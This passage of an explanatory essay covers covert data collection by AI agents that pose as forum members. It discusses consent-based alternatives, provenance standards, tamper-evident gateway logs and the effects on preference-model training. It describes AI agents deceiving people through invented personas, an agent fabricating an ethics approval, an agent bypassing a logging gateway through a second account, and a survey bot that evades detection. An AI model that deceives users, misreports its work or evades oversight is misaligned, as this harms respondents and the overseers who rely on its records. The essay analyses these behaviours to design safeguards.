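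An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers told some assistants to present social media as good for mental health and others to give a balanced account, then paid participants to discuss the subject. The one-sided assistants shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect had mostly disappeared by the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended. The instructions also told the assistants to stop arguing and help anyone who seemed distressed, a safeguard the letter agent would need too.

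The researchers also compared stealth and overt replies to the same messages. They took 437 conversations in which the assistant's first reply mentioned UBI before the participant had. For each opening message, they generated a new reply under the openly persuasive instructions. A reward model then scored both replies on how much users would probably like them. The stealth replies scored higher in 67% of pairs, by 0.41 standard deviations on average. They scored higher 80% of the time when the overt reply also mentioned UBI, but the scores were about equal when it didn't.

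This suggests people would find open advocacy more annoying than a discreet aside. But no person judged these pairs, and the researchers hadn't originally planned the comparison. They had also tuned the stealth instructions to sound natural. The overt replies all came from one model, DeepSeek V3.2, while some participants had chosen a more capable one, so part of the stealth replies' advantage could come from the model.

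Participants who got the hidden arguments rated their assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than those who had an ordinary assistant did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An operator that expects to gain from posing as a peer should consider that even a restrained hidden purpose can put people off.

Asking for consent limited who took part. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The final sample contained more Democrats and more regular voters than the electorate. The researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the warning about persuasion may have made them more guarded. A covert study could have avoided some of these problems, but only by manipulating people's political views without asking them.

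The consent was still weaker than Wendler and Miller recommend. People who read "You might encounter persuasive information" would not learn from it that their own assistant may have secret instructions to change their minds. The ethics section describes the consent process and a system that alerted staff to unsafe conversations, but it doesn't mention a debriefing. Ethics offices at both universities classed the study as exempt from full review. The letter team could copy the design with a more specific consent notice and a debriefing, which would take little extra effort.

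### A forum that opts in

A mock forum can't show how members of a real community treat each other. To study that, the team could ask a forum's moderators for permission and post a notice that AI accounts will take part for, say, six weeks. The agent's software would save replies only from members who click a button to opt in. This gives stronger consent than the opt-out arrangement some researchers propose, which would count members who never saw the notice as having agreed.

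The volunteers would know that any account might be an AI, but not which accounts were. Dvorak and colleagues' finding about uncertain partners suggests that this might not change the volunteers' behaviour much, although the participants in that study were playing games with strangers, not advising people in a community they care about.

The most likely failure is that threads are shared, so people who never joined the study will also read the agent's post and may reply, and a volunteer may quote them. Discarding their words protects their data but doesn't give back the time they spent helping. The team could avoid this by keeping the study in a section of the forum that only volunteers can enter. A small forum may also supply too few volunteers, or mostly ones who already like AI.

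### An archive used with permission

People have asked forums for help with difficult letters for decades, and some of those threads contain two drafts and a clear verdict. The team could look for such threads, ask the platform for access, and ask the posters for permission to use their posts. It could also invite people to donate their own threads.

These answers are more realistic than those from an experiment, because nobody wrote them for a study. But the company can't choose the letters, vary one sentence at a time, or show the drafts in random order, and later replies may echo earlier ones. Permission is also hard to get, because old accounts become inactive and a platform's licence doesn't show that the authors agree. Recent archives may also contain answers to undisclosed AI accounts, as the Zurich threads did.

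### How far consent can scale

Operators who worry that these methods are too slow for AI development may be helped by free software for running live experiments with groups of people and AI agents. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such platform, from Google DeepMind and others. In 12 months of public access, 88 experimenters used it to create 597 experiments with 9,195 participants. The paper defines a participant as a human or an AI agent, so the number of people may be lower.

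People join a study through a link, often from a recruitment service that pays them. Experimenters can give them pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Owl", put them in a chat with AI agents, and explain the study in a final "reveal" stage. One group of users ran product focus groups, which is close to what the letter company needs. The software doesn't obtain consent by itself, so someone has to write an honest consent form. A careless experimenter could also use it to mislead people without their agreement.

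*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* used Deliberate Lab for its policy discussions. In the experiment with 746 people, the researchers told the AI agents to be honest and non-deceptive. Participants rated the process as fair, but most would rather have spoken for themselves than have an agent represent them.

### Choosing a design for the letters

The right design depends on what the team wants to learn:

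| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Which letter do people prefer, and why? | An AI interviewer that says what it is, with a paid panel |
| How do people advise someone they take for a peer? | A mock forum with authorised deception |
| How does a real community treat a member who might be an AI? | A forum whose members opt in |
| What advice do people already give about estranged relatives? | An archive used with permission |

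The company wants to know which letter people prefer, so it should ask openly. Its customers will know that an AI wrote their drafts, so answers given to an openly identified AI are arguably more relevant to the product than answers given to a fictional brother.

If the company still suspects that disclosure distorts the result, it can test this with consent. It would recruit 800 people who accept authorised deception, tell half of them that a person is asking and the other half that an AI is, and compare the percentages who choose letter A. A test of that size would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points but probably miss one of five, which would take about 3,100 people to detect reliably. If the two groups' answers are close enough for the company's purposes, its AI doesn't need to pose as a peer. If they differ, the company has learned how much the asker's identity matters,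 and it can keep using the panel for questions where it matters.

A university team whose question fits none of these designs can ask an ethics board for a waiver. A company that could use one of these designs but finds them too slow or expensive should not ask the question.

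## What a provenance record must contain

Suppose the letter company recruits a panel, asks openly and gets proper consent, but still has the 800 answers from the forum. Only the panel agreed to let its answers be used for training, but after some tidying, both sets are rows containing two letters and a choice. Someone who opens the file a year later needs a provenance record to tell them apart.

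Several existing standards for describing where data come from cover dates, licences and file formats fairly well. They cover who asked the question much less well, and include almost nothing about who the respondent thought was asking.

### What the existing standards cover

Most later work builds on *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer written questions about why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it. Some of these questions suit covert elicitation well. The creators state who collected the data, whether an ethics board reviewed the work, and whether people received notice and consented, and they reproduce the wording people saw. An honest letter company would have to write "no notice, no consent", but it would not have to mention the invented brother, because no question covers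 who the collectors pretended to be. A datasheet is also voluntary and describes a whole dataset, and people can easily copy the data without it.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wanted something shorter that software could read. Garrepy's *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards* reports that the consortium proposed eight categories in November 2023 and reduced them to three standards in version 1.0.0. That version also covers the consent language people saw when a company collected their personal data.

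The standards body OASIS then took over the work. In its *Call for Participation* (2025), OASIS planned to finish the standard by late 2025, but the version it released for public comment in *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) was still a committee draft, dated 7 May 2026. Lisa Bobbitt, who co-chairs the committee, lists the baseline fields in the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, including the issuer, source, method, privacy level and licence. The letter company could accurately enter its own name as issuer and "AI agent" as method without telling readers that the agent had passed for a person.

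These standards also describe data too coarsely. Version 1.0.0 applies to whole datasets, and OASIS plans tags for databases, tables and columns. In the forum data, 680 public answers and 120 private ones would share columns, so a single privacy tag would be wrong for one group. The company could split the table in two, but the 60 answers that mention health would need another split, and so would every later withdrawal. It is simpler to give each row an identifier that links to its own record.

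IBM tested the Alliance's standards on its own datasets. In *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), it suggests that the form require the name of the tool used to protect privacy rather than a statement that the data are anonymised, because whether data count as anonymised depends on legal definitions. An engineer who had deleted the usernames from the forum answers, for example, might tick "anonymised" in good faith, although a search engine would still find the public posts. OASIS cites a 58% reduction in the time IBM took to clear third-party data, and 62% for IBM's own data, but IBM acknowledges that other improvements made at the same time contributed. Faster clearance also doesn't show that the records were correct.

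Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files, columns and licence so that other software can find and load them. The AI Alliance, an industry group, began its catalogue of open datasets by analysing Croissant descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for how the data was collected and for sensitive information. The collection field takes free text, so a company could disclose there that its AI agents posed as peers, but it could also write only "online forum".

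The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model of provenance, in 2013. W3C (2013) lists several uses of provenance, including deciding whether to trust information and checking whether a process met its requirements. PROV describes entities (such as a message or a table), activities (such as posting or filtering), and agents, which may be people, organisations or software. It connects them with standard links, such as one entity "was derived from" another or one agent "acted on behalf of" another. PROV can therefore record who asked a question, including that software posted it for a company. It has no built-in term for what the person answering believed, but *The PROV Ontology* (W3C, 2013) explains that users can add their own terms. This makes PROV a good basis for the record the forum answers need.

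Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) content credentials are signed statements attached to a media file that describe its origin and edits. They could show that a picture in the agent's post came from an AI tool. They are less useful for the 800 answers, which people typed into a forum as plain text. A credential on the agent's post also wouldn't establish what respondents knew unless the forum displayed it and they looked at it.

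Consent has its own standard, ISO/IEC TS 27560, which is described in *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*. Under this standard, a consent record holds details of the processing, the privacy notices, the sources of the data, and events such as giving or withdrawing consent. The person can get a copy as a receipt. This would work well for the paid panel. For the forum, where there was no consent to record, the company should enter "none", because if it leaves the record out, a later reader can't tell whether someone lost the record or never asked for consent.

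*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) comes closest to proposing a field for what contributors believed. It lists the uses *or audiences* to which data creators consent among the things a unified standard should record. For the woman who wrote about her depression, the audience was one forum member with a family problem. Recording that would at least reveal the mismatch with a company's training team, though not how the mismatch came about.

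### What developers have to publish

Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form for this summary as a "common minimal baseline". The *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the provider, the model, the types and amount of data, and where the data came from.

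The forum answers don't quite fit any of its categories. If the letter company sold them to a large developer, the developer would probably list them under private datasets from third parties, in the part for data that rightsholders have not licensed. If the letter company itself provided a general-purpose model, it might consider the "user data" category, although the 800 people never chose to use its product. Neither category has a field for how the agent introduced itself.

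*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers a way to grade these summaries using weighted questions about whether each field is complete, correct, relevant and consistent with the provider's other documents. This could expose a provider that leaves fields blank. But a provider can answer every question in the template truthfully and completely and still omit the deception, because none of the questions cover it.

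California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use. The amended text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve items. For the forum answers, the letter company would have to give:

- the source or owner of the dataset, and how the data serve the product's purpose;
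- the number of data points (a range will do) and the type of label, here a choice between two letters;
- the period of collection, and the date when the company first used the data in development;
- any cleaning or modification, and its purpose;
- whether the data include personal information, aggregate consumer information or copyrighted material, and whether the company bought or licensed them;
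- whether the system's development used synthetic data.

The item on personal information requires less disclosure than it appears to. It uses the definition in California's privacy law, which exempts public information, so a company that trained only on the 680 public answers could publish "no personal information" and probably be right. If it also trained on the 120 private messages, it would have to publish "yes", but it wouldn't have to disclose how it got them. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that AB 2013 doesn't define the "high-level" summary it requires and provides no compliance mechanism.

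A reviewer can still use these publications to catch contradictions. If a company says it has never collected forum data but its California notice lists "community responses, October 2026", the company has to explain the difference.

### What audits of real datasets have found

Much of the documentation these systems call for is missing in practice. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that experts had selected for their wide use among developers. The collections were for fine-tuning models to be more helpful and less harmful, so they closely resemble the letter preferences. The 2024 version reported that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

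A newer audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), followed licences through the whole supply chain. It linked datasets and models on Hugging Face to the GitHub applications that used them, then examined those with permissive labels such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and the copyright notice.

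Among the 1,015 datasets with such a label, 96.5% lacked the licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. The share with both was 3.2% for models and 74.2% for applications. Developers evidently know how to document software but do not do the same for data.

Even good documentation was often lost. When a dataset had its licence text and notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it preserved the notice. When a model had them, only 5.75% of the applications built on it preserved the notice. If both rates held along a single chain, fewer than two notices in a hundred would get from the dataset to the finished application. A warning that "120 of these answers came from private messages" would have to be passed along the same chain, without even a licence condition requiring anyone to keep it.

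Jewitt and colleagues checked whether files were present, not whether the permission behind them was genuine. This matters for covert elicitation because a licence comes from whoever compiled the dataset. The letter company could publish the 800 answers with a complete MIT licence file and pass the audit, even though the respondents had licensed nothing.

Audits of consent have a similar limit. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of up to 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, for signs that image owners or website owners had set terms for scraping and AI training. Such signs are better suited to copied material than to opinions gathered in conversation. A forum's ban on crawlers doesn't cover an agent that logs in and starts a conversation, and people rarely attach terms of use to personal advice.

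### A record for one answer

Here is a record for the woman's private answer in the invented example. All the entries are invented too. The fields in this table come from existing standards, some of them slightly adapted:

| Field | Entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Answer 417, record version 3 | Data & Trust Alliance |
| Operator | The letter company, with a contact address | Data & Trust Alliance (issuer) |
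| Agent | Name, model version and software version; acted on behalf of the operator | PROV |
| Time | 3 October 2026, 21:14 UTC | PROV |
| Notice given | None | *Datasheets for Datasets*, ISO/IEC TS 27560 |
| Consent | None for storage or training | *Datasheets for Datasets*, ISO/IEC TS 27560 |
| Legal basis | None found | ISO/IEC TS 27560 (details of processing) |
| Ethics approval | None sought | *Datasheets for Datasets* |
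| Sensitive content | Her treatment for depression; a mention of her sister | Croissant's responsible AI extension |
| Permitted uses | None; held only to contact her and delete the answer | Data & Trust Alliance |
| Withdrawal | She has not been told, so she has had no chance to withdraw | ISO/IEC TS 27560 |
| Transformations | Message 417 → row 417 → comparison 417 | PROV |

The existing standards have no dedicated place for the remaining facts, so these fields are proposals. A company could add them to PROV as terms of its own:

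| Proposed field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | Full text of the forum post and of the private messages she received before answering, with letter A shown first |
| Origin of the question | The agent wrote it while following the instruction "find out which letter people like" |
| Identity presented | A forum member with an estranged brother; no such brother exists |
| AI status | Not disclosed; she didn't ask |
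| Purpose given | Choosing a letter to send; nothing about a company or training |
| Channel | Private message, with no other intended reader |
| Apparent belief | She was advising another member; inferred from "I hope he writes back to you" |

"Identity presented" and "AI status" need to be separate fields. An agent can disclose that it is an AI and still invent the brother, or it can post the bare question without claiming to be anybody. With a single "deception: yes/no" field, the company would have to decide what counts as deception before it could fill in the form, and it would have a strong incentive to decide in its own favour.

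The belief field, which records whom the person thought they were talking to, is the hardest to fill in because nobody can observe a belief. It should give the evidence next to the inference, so that a reviewer can disagree. Many people will have written only a short reply such as "A, definitely", and their entry should be "unknown; no sign of suspicion". Researchers running a study with consent can ask people afterwards what they believed, but the operator of a covert collection can't ask until it tells people what happened, and by then some may not remember what they assumed.

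A company that finds no legal basis should record "Legal basis: none found", odd as that may look. The alternative is usually a blank, which the next team may read as "not checked yet" and fill with something optimistic. Corrections should go into a new version of the record and leave the old one readable, because a reviewer would want to ask about a change from "none found" to "legitimate interests".

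The record should not contain the woman's message. It can point to a copy in a separate store with tighter access, so an engineer who only needs to know whether row 417 is usable doesn't have to read about her depression.

### Why the agent cannot write the record

An agent's own account of its conversations is an unreliable source for these records, although asking the agent would be the quickest way to fill in 800 of them. The account is more text generated by the same system that made up the brother. An agent filling in a field called "ethics approval" could easily invent a board, as one of the AI Village agents did. On a long task, an agent may also be working from condensed notes about its earlier steps, which no longer include the exact question it asked.

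The people around the agent also have a stake in what the record shows. *Decision Provenance* (2018) points out that a record that bears on responsibility can have onerous consequences for those who keep it, and that they may also keep one to argue that they did nothing wrong. It concludes that data need as much protection while they are being captured as they do once stored.

A reasonable design puts a separate program, a gateway, between the agent and the forum. The gateway holds the password to the forum account, so the agent can post only through the gateway. The gateway saves each outgoing message before sending it and each reply before the agent reads it. It also saves the operator's instructions and the model version at the start of the run. Neither the agent nor the staff who set its task can write to the gateway's records.

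The forum's own copy of the posts, with its message numbers and times, is a good independent check for as long as the forum keeps it. The agent's notes are also worth saving, labeled as such, because they may show that it considered saying it was an AI and decided not to, which the messages themselves would not show.

### What hashes and signatures add

A gateway log is still a file on the operator's computers, and somebody with enough access could edit it. A hash makes edits detectable. It is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a piece of data, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

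*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *mᵢ*)

Here *mᵢ* is the *i*-th message, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. Every evening the gateway sends the latest fingerprint to an outside service, which adds the time and signs it.

Suppose that in November a manager inserts "I am an AI agent" into the stored copy of the opening post from 3 October. This changes the hash of that entry and every later one, so the chain no longer matches what the outside service signed. Without the outside copy, the manager could recompute the whole chain, so hashes kept only inside the company protect the record against accidental changes but not against deliberate changes by the company.

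Short answers need some extra care. Anyone can compute the hash of "A" and the hash of "B" and work out which choice a fingerprint stands for. The gateway can prevent this by combining each message with its own long random number *rᵢ* and chaining only the result:

*cᵢ* = H(*rᵢ*, *mᵢ*)  and  *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *cᵢ*)

This also makes deletion possible. If the chain contained the messages themselves, removing the woman's message would break it. With the second version, the company erases *mᵢ* and *rᵢ* and keeps *cᵢ*, which by itself reveals practically nothing about what she wrote. The rest of the chain can still be verified. Erasing those values deletes only the log entry, and the rows made from her message have to be handled separately.

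None of this proves that the log is complete or that its entries are true. If the agent opened a second account and used it outside the gateway, those conversations would be missing from the chain without leaving a gap. A signature is equally valid whether the entry reads "consent: yes" or "consent: none". The record also cannot establish that a respondent was an adult, or what she believed.

*Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) points out that signatures, timestamps and hash chains support the integrity of data but don't settle who verifies them, who guarantees the result, or who is responsible when someone revokes permission or disputes the record. It proposes an organisation that would act rather like a notary between sellers and buyers of data. Such an organisation would be excessive for 800 opinions about a letter. A university's data office or an outside auditor could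 presumably hold the nightly fingerprints and compare them when somebody complains, as long as the operator can't dismiss the office or auditor for finding a mismatch.

### How the links break

The record for answer 417 is useful only while it stays linked to the data that people train models on. Ordinary data processing breaks that link in several ways, usually by accident.

Summaries are the simplest case, and each one needs a list of the identifiers of the answers it draws on. Suppose the agent reports that "55% preferred letter A, mostly because it apologises sooner". If the woman later withdraws, the company can recalculate the percentage from the remaining rows (439 out of 799, which is still 55%). It can't remove her answer's influence on the explanation "because it apologises sooner", since nobody recorded which answers the agent used. The list should come from the program that selected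 the answers, not from the agent's recollection.

Merging near-duplicate answers can erase provenance, and the loss is easy to miss because merging looks like harmless cleaning. If twelve people wrote some version of "A, it's warmer", a script that removes near-duplicates will keep one row and one identifier. The other eleven identifiers are lost, even though those people's agreement may be why the row looks reliable. If the surviving row came from the consenting panel and some of the others came from the forum, the merged row also appears to have full permission. The merged row should carry all twelve identifiers and the strictest of their permissions.

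Comparisons lose even more information. Preference data often have just three columns: the task, the preferred text and the rejected text. The forum produces 440 identical rows in which A beats B, and 360 in which B beats A. Once somebody has dropped the identifiers and shuffled the table, nobody can find the woman's row. But if the rows are identical, deleting *any* one of the 440 has the same effect on the dataset as deleting hers, provided that the company still knows she chose A. This doesn't work if the rows include reasons or give some respondents more weight than others. It also fails if the 800 votes were combined into a single row marked "A preferred", because removing one vote would leave that row unchanged.

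Rewriting can completely hide where an opinion came from. A developer might have a language model turn the respondents' reasons into polished critiques of each letter and label the results "synthetic data". That label is accurate and would satisfy the item on synthetic data in California's law, but it omits that a critique praising letter A for sounding "like something a sister would send" comes from a private message. PROV's "was derived from" link can record this if the rewriting script adds one for every critique.

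Each of these steps should therefore be a program that outputs a row only if the row includes the identifiers of its sources. This takes little work to build in from the start, but adding it later means guessing from a critique's polished wording which of 800 strangers it came from.

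## Whether the answers are fit to train a preference model

Suppose all 800 respondents in the invented example learned what had happened and let the company train on their answers. The curator, who decides what goes into a training dataset, would still have to ask whether the answers measure the preference the model is supposed to learn. The deception makes this doubtful in ways that permission can't fix, although some of the same problems occur in data from willing participants.

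### From a reply to a trained model

Developers turn forum replies into a training signal in four steps:

1. Reply: a member writes "A, it's warmer".
2. Comparison: a script reduces this to a prompt ("write a letter to my estranged brother"), a preferred text (letter A) and a rejected text (letter B). It usually drops the reason, along with whatever the agent said about the brother.
3. Reward model: developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to score preferred texts above rejected ones.
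4. Policy training: the assistant, which engineers call the policy, writes several letters for each prompt. The reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team that trained reward models on forum votes, gives the standard mathematics for the third step. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the two letters have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

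P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Adding ten points to both letters' scores doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. For the 800 answers, it minimises

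−440 ln P − 360 ln(1 − P)

which is smallest when P = 440/800 = 0.55. The score gap that gives this probability is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

This works only if the dataset keeps all 800 choices. If someone merges them into a single row marked "A preferred", a bigger gap between the scores for A and B always fits that row better, so the model trains toward certainty on a question that split people 440 to 360. *VPO* (2024) avoids this by using the vote counts to set a target probability.

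### If disclosure would have changed the answers

Suppose that 520 of the 800 would have preferred letter A had they known an AI was asking. The gap would be ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, three times as large. The experiments on disclosure don't establish whether letters would produce such a shift, so this number only illustrates how far off the measured gap could be.

Nothing in the covert data would reveal the mistake. Allowing for chance, 440 out of 800 is compatible with a gap between roughly 0.06 and 0.34, far below 0.62. Asking another 8,000 members in the same way would only narrow the range around 0.20.

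The reward model would learn that whatever distinguishes letter A, perhaps an early apology, is a slight advantage when it is really a large one. This matters because a policy trades one feature against another. Suppose a joke in the second paragraph is worth 0.4 points and points add up. Letter B plus a joke then beats letter A by 0.20 on the covert scores but loses by 0.22 on the open ones. The covert data would therefore teach the assistant to add a joke and postpone the apology.

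Policy training can also exaggerate a preference. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies its original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.1, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A 88% of the time under the covert scores and 99.8% under the open ones. So even if the scores accurately reflect that 45% of people wanted B, the policy can write it far less than 45% of the time. Some methods, including the one in *WorldPM*, rescale the scores within each group of responses, which makes the size of a gap matter less than it otherwise would and which letter scores higher matter more.

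### Which figure is the right target

The letter company's customers know that an AI writes their drafts, which is a reason to prefer the 520. But a customer also has a real brother and will send him the letter, and the covert respondents thought they were advising someone in that position. People who know that an AI is asking may assume that nobody will send anything and just pick the better piece of writing. That is a reason to prefer the 440, and an operator who defends covert collection this way has a point.

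The company can get both advantages by truthfully telling people that an AI company is asking and that customers who have lost touch with a relative will send letters like these. If the answers still came out at 55%, the covert figure would have been right, but the company could not have known that without asking openly.

Both figures come from onlookers. Nobody has asked the customer, who has to live with the letter, or the brother, who has to read it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's presumptions that pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values and that one model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences. Economists disagree about whether preferences can be aggregated at all.

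### Advice for someone who does not exist

The agent invented a history for its brother, and respondents presumably relied on it. If the post said that the asker had missed their mother's funeral, opening the letter with an apology is sensible advice. Once the script drops the post, the row seems to show that letters to estranged brothers in general should open with an apology, and a customer whose brother stole from her would get the same letter.

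*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. The paper proves that ordinary preference training combines these contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above an alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this rule can fail to choose an option that would beat every other one head to head.

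The forum's numbers can show how. Suppose the agent had offered a third letter, C, and the members split into two camps:

| | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 people | A, B, C | 880 | 440 | 0 |
| 360 people | B, C, A | 0 | 720 | 360 |
| Total | | 880 | 1,160 | 360 |

Letter A beats B by 440 to 360, and beats C by the same margin. But a reward model trained on each pair equally often would give B the highest score. That isn't obviously wrong, since B is nobody's last choice, but the company never decided to rank the letters this way and may not know that it is doing so.

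Willing annotators routinely judge invented scenarios, so the fiction alone is not the main problem. Keeping the whole post as part of the prompt would leave much less of the context hidden. This is harder for the 120 private conversations, where the agent may have made up slightly different details about the brother for each person.

### How the agent's question steers the replies

Small changes to a question can change which answer ranks first. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 49 people from advice-giving jobs, such as teaching and counselling, rank four edited replies to each of several Reddit posts about self-discipline. The raters put human comments polished by a language model first when asked which reply was best overall, but put polished replies from GPT-4o first when asked which of the same replies would help most over the coming months. The sample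 was small and the comparison exploratory, but "which should I send?" and "which would make him write back?" could easily have different top-ranked answers too.

If an operator rewards an agent for the number of replies it gets, the agent might also learn to ask questions that attract strong reactions. In Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, a moderator describes marketers' posts that do this with vague but highly engaging questions. People who react strongly have not necessarily thought their answers through.

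The choice of letters also restricts the answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among chatbot responses that expressed different values. They also checked what 21 language models write by default. In English, the models' responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model contained none that reflected traditional values, or none that put security ahead of self-expression. Someone who wants the letter to mention a shared faith can't express that by choosing between two secular drafts.

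This last fault is unrelated to deception, since an honest survey with the same two letters would also have it. Asking the model for several deliberately different drafts helped a great deal in the same study.

### Who answers on an advice forum

The 800 respondents chose to join an advice forum and to answer this post. They may be more patient than the company's customers, or more likely to have lost touch with a relative.

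There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. The closest comes from *WorldPM*, which trained the same language model separately on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of three forums, treating the answer with more votes as the preferred one. It then tested how well each version predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The Reddit version was right 55.1% of the time, the Quora version 60.2%, and the StackExchange version 62.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reddit votes therefore only weakly predicted what those chatbot users liked.

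The forums also differ in subject and style, so self-selection can't explain the whole difference. A version trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 62.9%, which is evidence against that explanation because mathematics enthusiasts aren't a typical group. Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. With 15 million StackExchange pairs, the reward models became steadily better at spotting flawed answers but showed no clear trend on subjective preferences.

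Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. A company can do this with a panel whose members have volunteered their age and background. On the forum, it could learn these details only by profiling the members.

### Approval mistaken for quality

People can like a response for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one language model to adopt several personalities, including one that put accuracy first and one that flattered the user as much as possible. When a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, a version with no special instructions with 59.6%, and the flatterer with 8.7%.

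Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one version. They found the accurate version less satisfying than any other and rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the flattering one. In a separate study closer to the letter example, 198 people revised emails with feedback from these assistants. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

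Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they don't claim that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. They also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. Either explanation is a problem for a reward model trained on approval, which would learn to give both lower scores.

A forum member may similarly prefer a letter because it makes the sender look good. The natural test of the letter's quality would be whether the brother writes back, but nobody can run that test when the brother does not exist.

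### Respondents who are bots

An operator that runs an undisclosed agent has little reason to assume that all the other accounts belong to people. Dataconomy mentions a concern that bots already post questions on Reddit to produce training data, and other bots may answer them.

The best evidence comes from paid surveys. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys under a consistent invented identity, with realistic reading times and plausible typing errors. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to reverse the predicted result.

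Since Westwood showed that AI agents could answer surveys, researchers have tried to measure how often they do. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 detection tests into a survey and kept the five that worked best. These flagged 2.4% of the people who took the survey in person and every commercial AI agent that had simple instructions. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents flagged ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of them may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

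Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study that found a much lower rate of AI-generated responses. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, though about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. Mechanical Turk was the worst source in these studies, but the true rate elsewhere remains uncertain.

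Forum members aren't paid to answer, so they have less reason to use a bot. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found little machine-written text overall. The share peaked at 8.5% of the comments they analysed in a forum for teenagers and stayed minimal in mental health forums. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments and found that machine-written ones had not increased faster in informational communities than in others.

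These results are reassuring but don't settle the matter for the letters. The second study compares communities with each other, so it could miss a rise across all of them. La Cava and colleagues considered only texts of at least 250 tokens, very roughly 190 words, because detectors are unreliable on shorter ones. Most replies to a question about two letters would be far shorter.

Even if only a tenth of the respondents were bots, they could account for most of the apparent preference. If 80 of the 800 respondents were bots and 72 of those chose letter A, then 368 of the 720 people chose it, or 51%. The gap among people would be 0.04 instead of 0.20.

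The operator also lacks the best tools for finding them. The most effective test in the platform study measured how people typed, which researchers can do on their own survey page, but an operator on somebody else's forum sees only the finished text. That text may be fluent and sensible even when an AI agent wrote it. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) note in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an AI agent can write at length about a shampoo it has never used. It can also give fluent advice on a family quarrel with no experience of family life.

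### Datasets mined from forums and datasets built with volunteers

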